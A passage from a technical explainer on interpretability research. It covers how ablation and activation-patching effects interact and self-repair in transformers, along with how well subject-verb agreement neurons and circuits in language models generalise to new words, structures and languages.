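PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The NIE is what the model loses when only M changes, and the PIE is what it gains when only M returns to normal. Pearl's aspirin experiment measures the PIE.

M moves between the same two values in both cases, so if its effect did not depend on anything else, the two numbers would be equal. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

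INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. Three simple cases show what the terms pick up.

| How the output depends on M and the rest | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

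Removing M has no effect on the output if another component can produce it without M, even though M could also produce the whole output alone. When the output requires both components, removing M destroys it, even though M produces nothing by itself.

Interactions arise in transformers because the residual stream always carries other information past M, and later layers combine the two nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

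INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses M, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later layers' response (a matrix of second derivatives). The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar internal states or when the later layers respond almost linearly. It is often zero in the artificial transformers that some benchmarks use, which a program compiles from written rules. The researchers found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 of these, so a method that does well on such a benchmark may still fail on a trained model.

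### Head L9H9 and the heads it depends on

The researchers computed all three quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompts from the task with names. The altered prompts contained random names without repeats. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
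| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

Restoring L9H9 on an altered prompt raises the margin by 2.575, more than any other head does. Removing it from a normal prompt lowers the margin by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, so almost nine tenths of its effect disappears when the rest of the model is processing the normal prompt. Removing L9H6 gives an even more misleading result, because the model's answer improves slightly. A researcher who ranked the 144 heads by NIE and kept the top 26 would discard one of the three name movers.

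L5H5 and L8H6 have the opposite pattern, with a large ablation effect but almost no effect when restored alone. L5H5 helps the model detect that "John" has already appeared, and its signal changes almost nothing in a prompt with no repeated name. The circuit works much less well without L5H5, and the head's score of 1.082 measures that loss. Reading the score as the head's own contribution to the answer would overstate that contribution by a factor of about 50.

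### Removing more heads can do less damage

Groups of components interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads together lowered the margin by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68.

The other 118 heads account for the difference. They help a little while the circuit is intact, so removing them lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the margin by 1.08. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few odd examples can't explain it. The circuit's effect as a share of the effect of all heads would be 129%.

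The effect of removing a group equals the sum of its members' NIEs plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, and the individual scores include none of them. Individual scores can mislead even when only two components are involved. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, ablating one early MLP layer lowered the researchers' measure by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

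### How far the agreement results are reassuring

For subject-verb agreement, the rankings of heads by NIE and by PIE had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with names, the correlation falls from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Close prompts help because they keep both δ_M and δ_B small in the formula for INT.

For studies that rank heads with a paired swap on minimal pairs, it hardly matters for that contrast whether they remove the singular signal or restore it. A head like L9H9 is unlikely to drop far down the list either way. However, the result supports less than it may seem to.

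A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. If the rest of the model cancelled half of every head's contribution, the correlation would still be 1. It is also a poor guide to any single head. In a list of 144 heads, one can fall 44 places while the others keep their order, and the correlation is still 0.996.

The result also concerns paired swaps on attention heads, rather than zero or mean ablation of neurons. Zero and mean ablation may set a component to a value it takes on neither prompt, so the argument from similar prompts no longer applies. A neuron like R, which stays inactive as long as P carries a clear signal, might not respond at all to a swap from singular to plural, but would respond if an ablation silenced P.

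Small interactions can also mean that the prompts don't test part of the mechanism. In the task with names, the correlation rose to 0.919 when the altered prompts only swapped the two names. One name is repeated in both versions of the prompt, so ranking by NIE left out all four heads in L5H5's group, which help detect repetition. Similarly, a head that finds the subject of a sentence may behave identically on "The key" and "The keys", and then neither ranking will include it.

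A small interaction also doesn't mean that a component is relevant to agreement. In the toy model, swapping the value of D, the "dog" neuron, moves the preference for "is" by 5 on both "The dog" and "The dogs", so NIE and PIE are both 5 and INT is 0.

### Reading the interaction as a warning

Ranking components by PIE to correct for interactions causes other errors. Of the nine heads in the names circuit that help detect the repeated name, only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT alongside the NIE to indicate whether a conclusion depends on the prompt. The NIE measures a component's effect while the rest of the model processes a, and the PIE measures it while the rest processes a′. When the two are far apart, as they are for L9H9, no single number describes how much the component contributes. For an agreement neuron, a large INT would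 mean that its effect on "The key" can't be assumed to hold for "The keys".

The check takes only one more run per component and prompt pair, but INT doesn't identify which other component is responsible, so researchers still have to remove components in combination to find out which ones compensate for which. Removing the name movers changed the effects of three documented backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) by 0.02 or less, even though all three have a negative INT, as one would expect of heads that duplicate the name movers. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. L11H2 has an INT close to 0, but it went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

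Averages can also hide how much an effect depends on the prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean. A study that reports INT should therefore also report how much INT varies across prompts.

### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair usually comes from components that were already opposing the ablated component, in proportion to its signal. For example, attention head L11H2 was working against the right answer before the name movers were removed. Removing a component's signal also removes the opposition to it. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this loss of opposition from a backup that switches on, because it measures the model only before and after the removal.

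They therefore vary the signal gradually. For a pair of prompts, let m be the midpoint between a component's two values and Δ the value on the other prompt minus the value on this one. Replacing the component's activity with any value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the other prompt (as in a paired swap), and 0 is the midpoint between them.

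Zero ablation can give almost any dose on this scale. Suppose a number neuron has a value of 3 on "The key" and 1 on "The keys", so the midpoint is 2. On "The key", Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to 0 gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. The neuron now wrongly signals "plural", twice as strongly as it does on "The keys". On "The keys", Δ is 2 and the same ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the correct plural signal. Neither ablation removes the information about number, which was the experimenter's aim. Replacing the value with the mean of 2 would have given a dose of 0 on both prompts.

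Mean ablation can produce a large dose when a component's two values are close together, because dividing by Δ magnifies a small distance from the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resampling gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the randomly chosen prompt belongs to the same class.

Their main experiments asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a factual statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gave these core neurons various doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, supported or opposed the correct verdict at each dose. They modelled the result as a straight line:

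effect = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how a direction's contribution depends on the core. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal fades; if it is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes the signal on. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the line for true statements gives an effect of −1.06 at the normal dose, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 at the opposite value. When the core is ablated to its midpoint, this neuron still opposes the correct verdict, though less strongly. A researcher who saw its contribution rise by 0.73 might mistake it for a backup.

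Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The nonzero slopes show that these directions respond to the dose, but not that the responses are linear. To test linearity, lines were fitted to the effects at three doses and used to predict the effects at two intermediate doses. The typical error was 9% of each direction's range. A curve through the same three points predicted the effects better, so the response is smooth and roughly, but not exactly, linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off.

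The researchers chose the 81 directions because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical of the whole model.

### One cause or several

In an earlier study, published in 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They attributed part of it to normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before making its prediction, so removing one contribution can amplify the others. They attributed another part to a few late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head, similar to a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism, and calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

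The strongest evidence that compensation has several causes comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who split the compensation in the task with names into parts that add up to the total. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict, supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing less. The net change in all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14.

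The 0.51 covers every component that the researchers had not removed or classified as copy suppression. Some of these could be counterweights too, so the 0.51 doesn't necessarily come from dormant backups. But normalisation is clearly a separate cause, and its effect in this model is not negligible.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2 small. Of the ten circuit heads in layers that their intervention could reach, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest by far belonged to L10H7, which earlier researchers had identified as a copy-suppression head. A negative slope only means that a head contributes more as the core's signal fades, not that it was opposing the right answer beforehand. L10H2, one of the seven, was helping slightly even with the name movers in place in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so one could just as well describe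 it as a backup that responds gradually.

The theory would not cover a component that does nothing until an ablation activates it, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled such components out. Standing opposition seems to be a common cause of self-repair, and probably a major one, but results from one verdict task and ten attention heads are not enough to show that it is the only cause.

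The amount of self-repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads whose direct contributions added up to 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the model made up for the entire loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. On this task, at least, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence of irrelevance in a small model than in a large one. This matters for work on agreement, much of which uses small models such as GPT-2 small and pythia-1b. Large models still compensate, though. When the researchers prevented selected heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from responding to similar but somewhat larger damage, the loss at the output rose from 0.58 to 0.88.

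### Searching for components that work together

Researchers who already know the primary components can look for backups directly. Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the task with names, this method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that react to any disturbance. It worked less well in 12 further tests on four groups of heads, where the ranking agreed with directly measured compensation in 11 tests but the average correlation was only 0.12.

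When nobody knows the primary set, the search has to consider many combinations. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) trains a search that gives each attention head an adjustable chance of being selected. The search repeatedly draws a set of heads, swaps in their values from the altered prompt, and raises the chances of heads that belong to damaging sets. The sets start large so that a head and its backup can be drawn together, then shrink to help separate the important heads from the rest. In GPT-2 small, they go from 20 heads to 1.

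The search can also hold some later heads at their normal values to stop them from compensating. The idea comes from a philosophical puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw appears to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, it breaks only if Suzy throws. In the task with names, the backups as a group had a larger effect than the name movers when nothing was held fixed (0.74 versus 0.14). When the effects were averaged over different choices of which later heads to hold fixed, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 versus 0.60).

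The researchers compared the search with ordinary one-at-a-time swaps on five tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in three models. They used three measures, each of which gives more weight to small circuits and has a maximum of 1. These are the damage from removing the selected heads, how much of the behaviour remains when the model keeps only those heads, and the damage to the task minus the average damage to other tasks.

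| Ranking of heads | Damage | Behaviour kept | Damage minus harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Search, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| One head at a time, by NIE | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| One head at a time, by absolute size of NIE | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, the search is barely better than ranking heads by their individual NIEs. The second row looks better partly because the researchers tried dozens of settings for each task and kept the best by the same score the table reports. Keeping the sign of the individual effects mattered much more than searching over sets, since a ranking by absolute size mixes heads that support the behaviour with heads that oppose it.

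Holding all eligible later heads fixed did not reliably help either. It lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the third score but lowered the other two.

The search's clearest benefit is speed in large models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while testing every head separately took 97 minutes. In the two smaller models, the search was two to eight times slower than separate testing. Separate testing needs a run for every component on every prompt pair, while the search has a fixed number of steps. This could matter a great deal for neurons, because Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and even pythia-1b has about 131,000 MLP neurons. But Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ran the search only on heads, and a pool more than a hundred times larger may well need more steps.

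## Testing a neuron on new words, sentence structures and natural text

To find out how general a neuron's effect is, researchers have to vary more than the vocabulary. Ten held-out nouns were enough to show that the "dog" neuron in the toy model was not general, because its effect on them was exactly zero. But some neurons respond to the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Changing the nouns won't distinguish them from subject-number neurons if the subject is the only noun in each sentence, as in "The key" and "The car".

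### A ladder of held-out material

Suppose the original search used short prompts such as "The key". The tests are roughly ordered by how much their inputs differ from those prompts, from least to most.

| Held-out material | Example | False lead it removes |
|---|---|---|
| New nouns and verbs | "The lawyer", with "runs" and "run" as the verb forms | A neuron that responds to one noun or promotes one verb |
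| New sentence structures | "The key to the cabinets" | A neuron that follows the last noun, or depends on the subject's position |
| Natural text | "The walls of the nave", from an encyclopaedia | A neuron that matters only in the experimenter's artificial sentences |
| Other languages | "Der Arzt" ("the doctor") in German | A neuron that responds to English word forms, such as the ending "-s" |

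A neuron that fails the last test may still be part of the English mechanism. The failure is evidence only against the broader claim that the neuron encodes grammatical number in any language.

To test whether neurons found on one set of sentences also matter on new ones, some researchers measure the same neurons' effect on the new sentences. Others repeat the whole search on the new sentences and count how many neurons appear on both lists. The first method tests generality directly, while the overlap in the second also depends on where the lists are cut off. If each list holds 30 neurons, one that ranks 28th on the old sentences and 33rd on the new ones counts as unshared, even if its effect has hardly changed.

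### Two number units in an LSTM

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. It has two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They tested it on sentences from seven templates covering a range of structures, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and on natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected.

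Two units, 776 and 988, had far larger effects than any others. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy in the main conditions. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Subject | Other noun | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | singular | none | 100 | – | – |
| "The boys greet" | plural | none | 100 | – | – |
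| "The boy openly and deliberately greets" | singular | none | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The same | plural | none | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| "The boys near Pat greet" | plural | singular name | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| "The boy near the car greets" | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| The same | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The same | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The same | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
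| "The boy near the car kindly greets" | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The same | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Natural sentences | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters for agreement only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Neither matters much when the verb directly follows the subject, so a search on simple sentences would have missed both. Testing new sentence structures can therefore reveal agreement neurons as well as rule out neurons that only seemed to handle agreement.

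Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that register the number of the most recent noun. In "The boys greet", that noun is the subject, and ablating all ten units together does reduce accuracy on the easy templates. In "The boys near the car", the units switch to singular at "car". They would pass any test that changed only the nouns, but they fail when a single attractor like "car" comes between the subject and the verb. They help the network get easy sentences right, but they don't follow the rule that a verb agrees with its subject.

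The long-distance units can ignore "car" because of how an LSTM stores information. At each word, a unit updates its memory by the rule

C_t = f_t × C_(t−1) + i_t × C̃_t

where C_(t−1) is the old memory and C̃_t is a candidate value that depends on the new word. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t both lie between 0 and 1. A unit that has stored the number of "boys" will keep it as long as f stays near 1 and i near 0. Between the subject and the verb, units 776 and 988 do roughly this.

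A third unit, 1150, seems to control the two number units. It stays active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and its activity drops right afterwards. Its connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. These connections are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average. Unlike an ablation score alone, this wiring gives a reason to expect the number units to generalise, because it doesn't depend on which noun comes between the subject and the verb.

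On natural sentences, ablating the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating the singular unit lowered it by less than 10%. Averaging over mixed sentences can easily hide the effect of such a unit. Removing the singular unit, 988, lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. If such sentences made up a fifth of a test set and the unit did nothing elsewhere, the average loss would be less than 7 points. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that carefully constructed sentences are still necessary. Researchers can use natural text to check that a unit matters beyond constructed sentences, and templates to find out when it matters.

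### A prediction about nested sentences

Findings about one network could be an accident of its training. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the search in 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting values, in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They ranked the units by their individual effects and ablated them in growing groups. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were ablated, and every network reached chance before the fourth. As more units were ablated, accuracy fell to around 10% because the networks chose the singular verb almost every time.

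In seven networks, the most important unit represented both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other, whereas the English network had a separate unit for each. The networks had also developed similar units for gender, in which Italian adjectives agree with the subject. Ablating three of these gender units reduced agreement accuracy across an attractor to near chance.

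Having so few long-distance units should also limit what the networks can do. In a sentence that begins "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network has to store the fact that "son" is singular until it reaches "avoids". It also has to store the number of "girl", past "fathers", until it reaches "loves". If the long-distance units are already storing the number of "son", they have no room for the number of "girl". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, "loves".

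When the two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one, but did better than chance on the outer verb. When the two long dependencies came one after the other rather than one inside the other, it made almost no errors. In a matching experiment, 61 Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

The failure on this particular verb is better evidence than success on another set of held-out sentences, because fewer accounts of the network would predict the failure.

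### Similar layers, different neurons

Finlayson and colleagues studied the same question in transformers, using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In two of them, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses" and the inner clause of "The friend that the lawyers like". In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. In this study, a "neuron" is one of the numbers in the vector that each layer passes on, not an MLP neuron. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of these per layer.

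For each structure, they averaged the paired-swap effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer to profile where agreement neurons lie in the model. GPT-2 has two profiles. When the subject and verb are adjacent, the effects keep growing towards the last layers. When anything separates them, even one adverb, the effects peak at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the top. With random weights, the effects are tiny and almost vanish above the lowest layer, so the profiles result from training.

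Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two profiles as two mechanisms, but part of the difference could have a simpler cause. GPT-2 predicts each word from the position of the word before it. If the subject comes right before the verb, a last-layer change at the subject's position directly affects the prediction of the verb. If another word comes between them, information about number has to move to a later position first, so a last-layer change at the subject comes too late to affect the prediction. Swapping neurons at the subject would then give different profiles in the top layers even if there were only one agreement mechanism.

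That can't be the whole explanation, because Mueller, Xia and Linzen also found two profiles in models that fill in a blank, where the verb always has its own position. But they too leave open whether the model has two mechanisms or uses the result of one in different ways.

It is also unsafe to infer a shared mechanism from similar profiles. In XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in many different orders, all six structures have similar profiles, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model uses a single mechanism for all of them. If so, the same neurons should appear at the top of every list, but XLNet's lists overlapped less across structures than those of the other models.

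The two results are compatible because a profile shows how large the effects in a layer are but not which neurons produce them. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. In simple sentences, neurons 1 to 50 each have an effect of 0.2 and the rest have none. In sentences with a relative clause, only neurons 51 to 100 have an effect, again 0.2 each. The top 5% of neurons average 0.2 for both structures, so the profiles are identical, but no neuron has an effect in both. Two sets of 50 neurons chosen at random would share two or three on average.

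Finlayson and colleagues scored how linguistically similar the sentence structures are, for instance by whether they contain an attractor, and compared these scores with the overlap between neuron lists. In GPT-2, the scores matched the overlap well in layer 21 of 24. But for each model they present the layer that fits best, which makes the match look stronger than it is in the model as a whole.

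### New words and other languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen translated the prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, and multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks. For each language and sentence structure, they listed the 30 neurons in the whole model with the largest effects.

Within English, the lists of top agreement neurons for different structures overlapped well above chance in both models. The overlap across languages was much lower, though still significant for every structure in XGLM. In multilingual BERT it was rarely significant. Most of these neurons therefore seem to be specific to one language, even in models that handle all five.

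They also compared the English lists from their original prompts with those from their set of shorter, more common words. If the neurons responded only to agreement, the two lists for a given structure should have been almost identical. The lists overlapped substantially, especially in XGLM, but far from completely. The researchers conclude that some of the neurons may respond to particular words, or to words and number together. They still think the models have learned something more abstract, because the overlap remained significant and the profiles looked the same.

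Listing only the top 30 neurons could account for some of the shortfall. For simple English sentences in XGLM, about 1,150 neurons (4.5%) had to be changed together to match the effect of changing the subject itself. A list of 30 covers only a small part of such a group, and chance variation between prompts could easily change which 30 rank highest. Measuring how much the words themselves matter would require knowing how much the lists differ between two samples of the same words.

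More recently, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, 2026) ran paired swaps in 29 languages and five families of models. For each language, they mapped how strongly each attention head helped to restore the right verb form, and then correlated the maps. Languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar maps than languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't. English was in between, and its map moved closer to those of the first group for the third-person singular, the only case in which most English verbs take a special ending. When two languages whose verbs change with the subject shared important heads, those heads also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt.

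A rule about English words alone would not produce this pattern. However, all the prompts were explicit requests for a verb form ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense"), so the result may not carry over to ordinary sentences. The main comparison also ignores whether a head helps or hinders, so a head that supports the right form in Spanish and opposes it in German would still make the two maps more alike. And because a head produces a long vector, two languages could use the same head but rely on different neurons to prepare its input and process its output.

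### When different circuits do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low overlap between two lists of components is evidence for two mechanisms, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The study used an automatic search that removes unimportant connections between components until a small circuit remains, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task in which the model has to repeat an earlier sequence of tokens.

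The circuits for rare and common words differed, but the model may not process these words differently. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuit also improved performance on the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections common to most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeating the search with equally common words also produced different circuits. When several sets of connections work almost equally well, small differences between prompts can determine which set the search keeps.

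A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same result in all five models. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found separate circuits in those models. But they examined connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so they can't rule out that some neurons within those layers specialise in rare or common words.

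Changing the sentence structure may matter more than changing the words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that agreement circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two clearly separate groups, depending on the sentence template. It concludes that different templates trigger different circuits. Given the results of Makou and colleagues, that conclusion needs a transfer test to check whether a circuit found with one template also works on the other.

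Circuits sometimes fail such tests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran them on 32 variants of four other tasks. It measured faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. In one task, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 for the first item and 0.27 for the eighth. Circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that variants of a task share a mechanism or that they use separate ones, and a claim that an agreement circuit is general needs direct evidence.

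### A circuit of 18 neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence of this kind for agreement. They searched pythia-1b for components using 400 minimal pairs with a prepositional phrase, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". To evaluate a set of components C, they use two measures based on the agreement margin G, which is the average log probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of its partner's verb:

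necessity = (G_original − G_ablated) / G_original

sufficiency = (G_original − G_swapped) / (G_original − G_partner)

G_ablated is the margin when the components in C have their average values, and G_swapped is the margin when they have their values from the partner sentence. G_partner is the margin when the model reads the partner sentence itself. Necessity is the share of the margin that mean ablation removes. Sufficiency compares the effect of the paired swap with the effect of changing the subject itself. It doesn't show that the components could produce the margin with the rest of the model switched off.

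On 192 further pairs, the original margin was 3.48 and the partner margin was −3.48. Ablating the final circuit reduced the margin to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping its values changed the margin to −2.29, so its sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%. A sufficiency of 50% corresponds to a margin of zero, and above 50% the model on average prefers the wrong verb.

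The circuit has three parts. Ten neurons at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12, respond mainly to plural nouns. Head L13H7 carries the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, in layers 14 and 15, three neurons support the correct form and five oppose it.

Much of the selection was manual. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activity by an estimate of how strongly the margin responds to it. They added a few neurons suggested by other methods, for a total of 21 candidates, then dropped the three whose removal made the least difference. They describe several of these steps as judgement calls and don't claim to have found the smallest or best circuit.

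The search also covered only one route through the model, the one through L13H7. Ablating all the MLP layers on that route, together with the head, gave 83% necessity, and swapping them gave 88% sufficiency. The circuit comes close to both figures with about one six-thousandth of the neurons. But another head, L15H2, and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, so the circuit is not the complete mechanism.

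The route leaves out the first MLP layer, layer 0, because ablating it at the subject damages predictions much more than ablating a later one. Yao and colleagues suggest that this layer constructs the information about grammatical number and that their circuit only transports it. If so, neurons that detect that a particular noun is plural could be an important part of the mechanism and still lie outside the circuit.

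### Where the circuit holds and where it fails

The evaluation pairs were new, but they used the same 16 subject nouns as the search, so the figures of 78% and 83% don't show whether the result holds even for new nouns. Yao and colleagues ran further tests to check this.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (used in the search) | 78% | 83% |
| 13 new subjects, such as "lawyer" | not reported | 82% |
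| 36 new verbs, such as "runs" and "run" | not reported | 85% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| "The tall guard near the doctors" | not reported | 83% |
| "At the office, the guard near the doctors" | not reported | 85% |
| "The guard near the respected senior doctors" | not reported | 88% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | not reported | 42% |
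| 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles | 73% | 82% |

The results on new nouns and relative clauses rule out a circuit that depends on the original words or on prepositional phrases. The WikiText result adds less evidence of generality than it seems to, because all 80 examples begin with "The" and nearly all continue with a noun and a prepositional phrase, as in "The origins of Imagism". The examples mainly add variety in the nouns, which is still useful because every subject in the artificial sentences is a person with a job or role, while the WikiText subjects include walls, symptoms and budgets.

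Swapping values between templates is a stricter test, because if the circuit's values encoded "plural" only within one kind of sentence, they should have little effect in another. Yao and colleagues inserted values from sentences like "The guards that liked the doctor" into prepositional-phrase sentences and found 97% sufficiency. Sufficiency was 53% to 59% when they inserted values from short sentences like "The guards" into longer ones, although the reverse swaps worked well.

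The clear failure came when a single adverb, such as "often", preceded the verb. The swap reduced the margin from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb, whereas changing the subject itself would have reduced the margin to −3.87. The researchers suspect that the eight neurons near the output work only when the previous word is a noun, and that other neurons take over after an adverb. Swapping only the earlier parts of the circuit and then looking for neurons that respond would test this. Success on several structures doesn't guarantee success on the next, even when the next looks like a smaller change to the sentence, as adding "often" does compared with adding a relative clause.

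Yao and colleagues also tested which part of L13H7's output affects agreement. On prepositional-phrase sentences, the head alone had a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. A single learned direction in its 256-dimensional output gave about 71% on both measures, while the other 255 dimensions together gave slightly negative scores. The head's contribution to agreement on these sentences therefore comes almost entirely from that one direction. The tests on other templates used the whole circuit, so they don't show whether the same direction works there.

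A result about one version of a model may not hold for another. Early in training, at step 2,000, pythia-1b already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and L15H7 was the most important head, with a score of 49%. By the end, at step 143,000, accuracy was 94.8%, L15H7 had fallen to 4% and L13H7 had risen from almost nothing to 67%. Most of the important neurons had switched from one head to the other. The number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures fell from about 555 to 31, though not steadily. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m, and the models' answers would not have revealed any of these changes.

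### From the circuit to its neurons

All the figures in the table describe the whole circuit. They show that its 19 components together carry much of the information about number, for many nouns and in most of the structures tested, but they don't show that each neuron does so. The head alone accounts for 67% of the margin and the full circuit for 78%, so the circuit's score on WikiText sentences would hardly change even if one of its neurons had no effect there.

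Yao and colleagues measured the activity of the ten subject neurons on the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activity of 3.31 on plurals, −0.10 on singulars and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. This makes it very unlikely that the neuron responds to only one noun. But it could still have this average if it responded strongly to half of the plurals and not to the rest, and its activity doesn't show how much it affects the verb.

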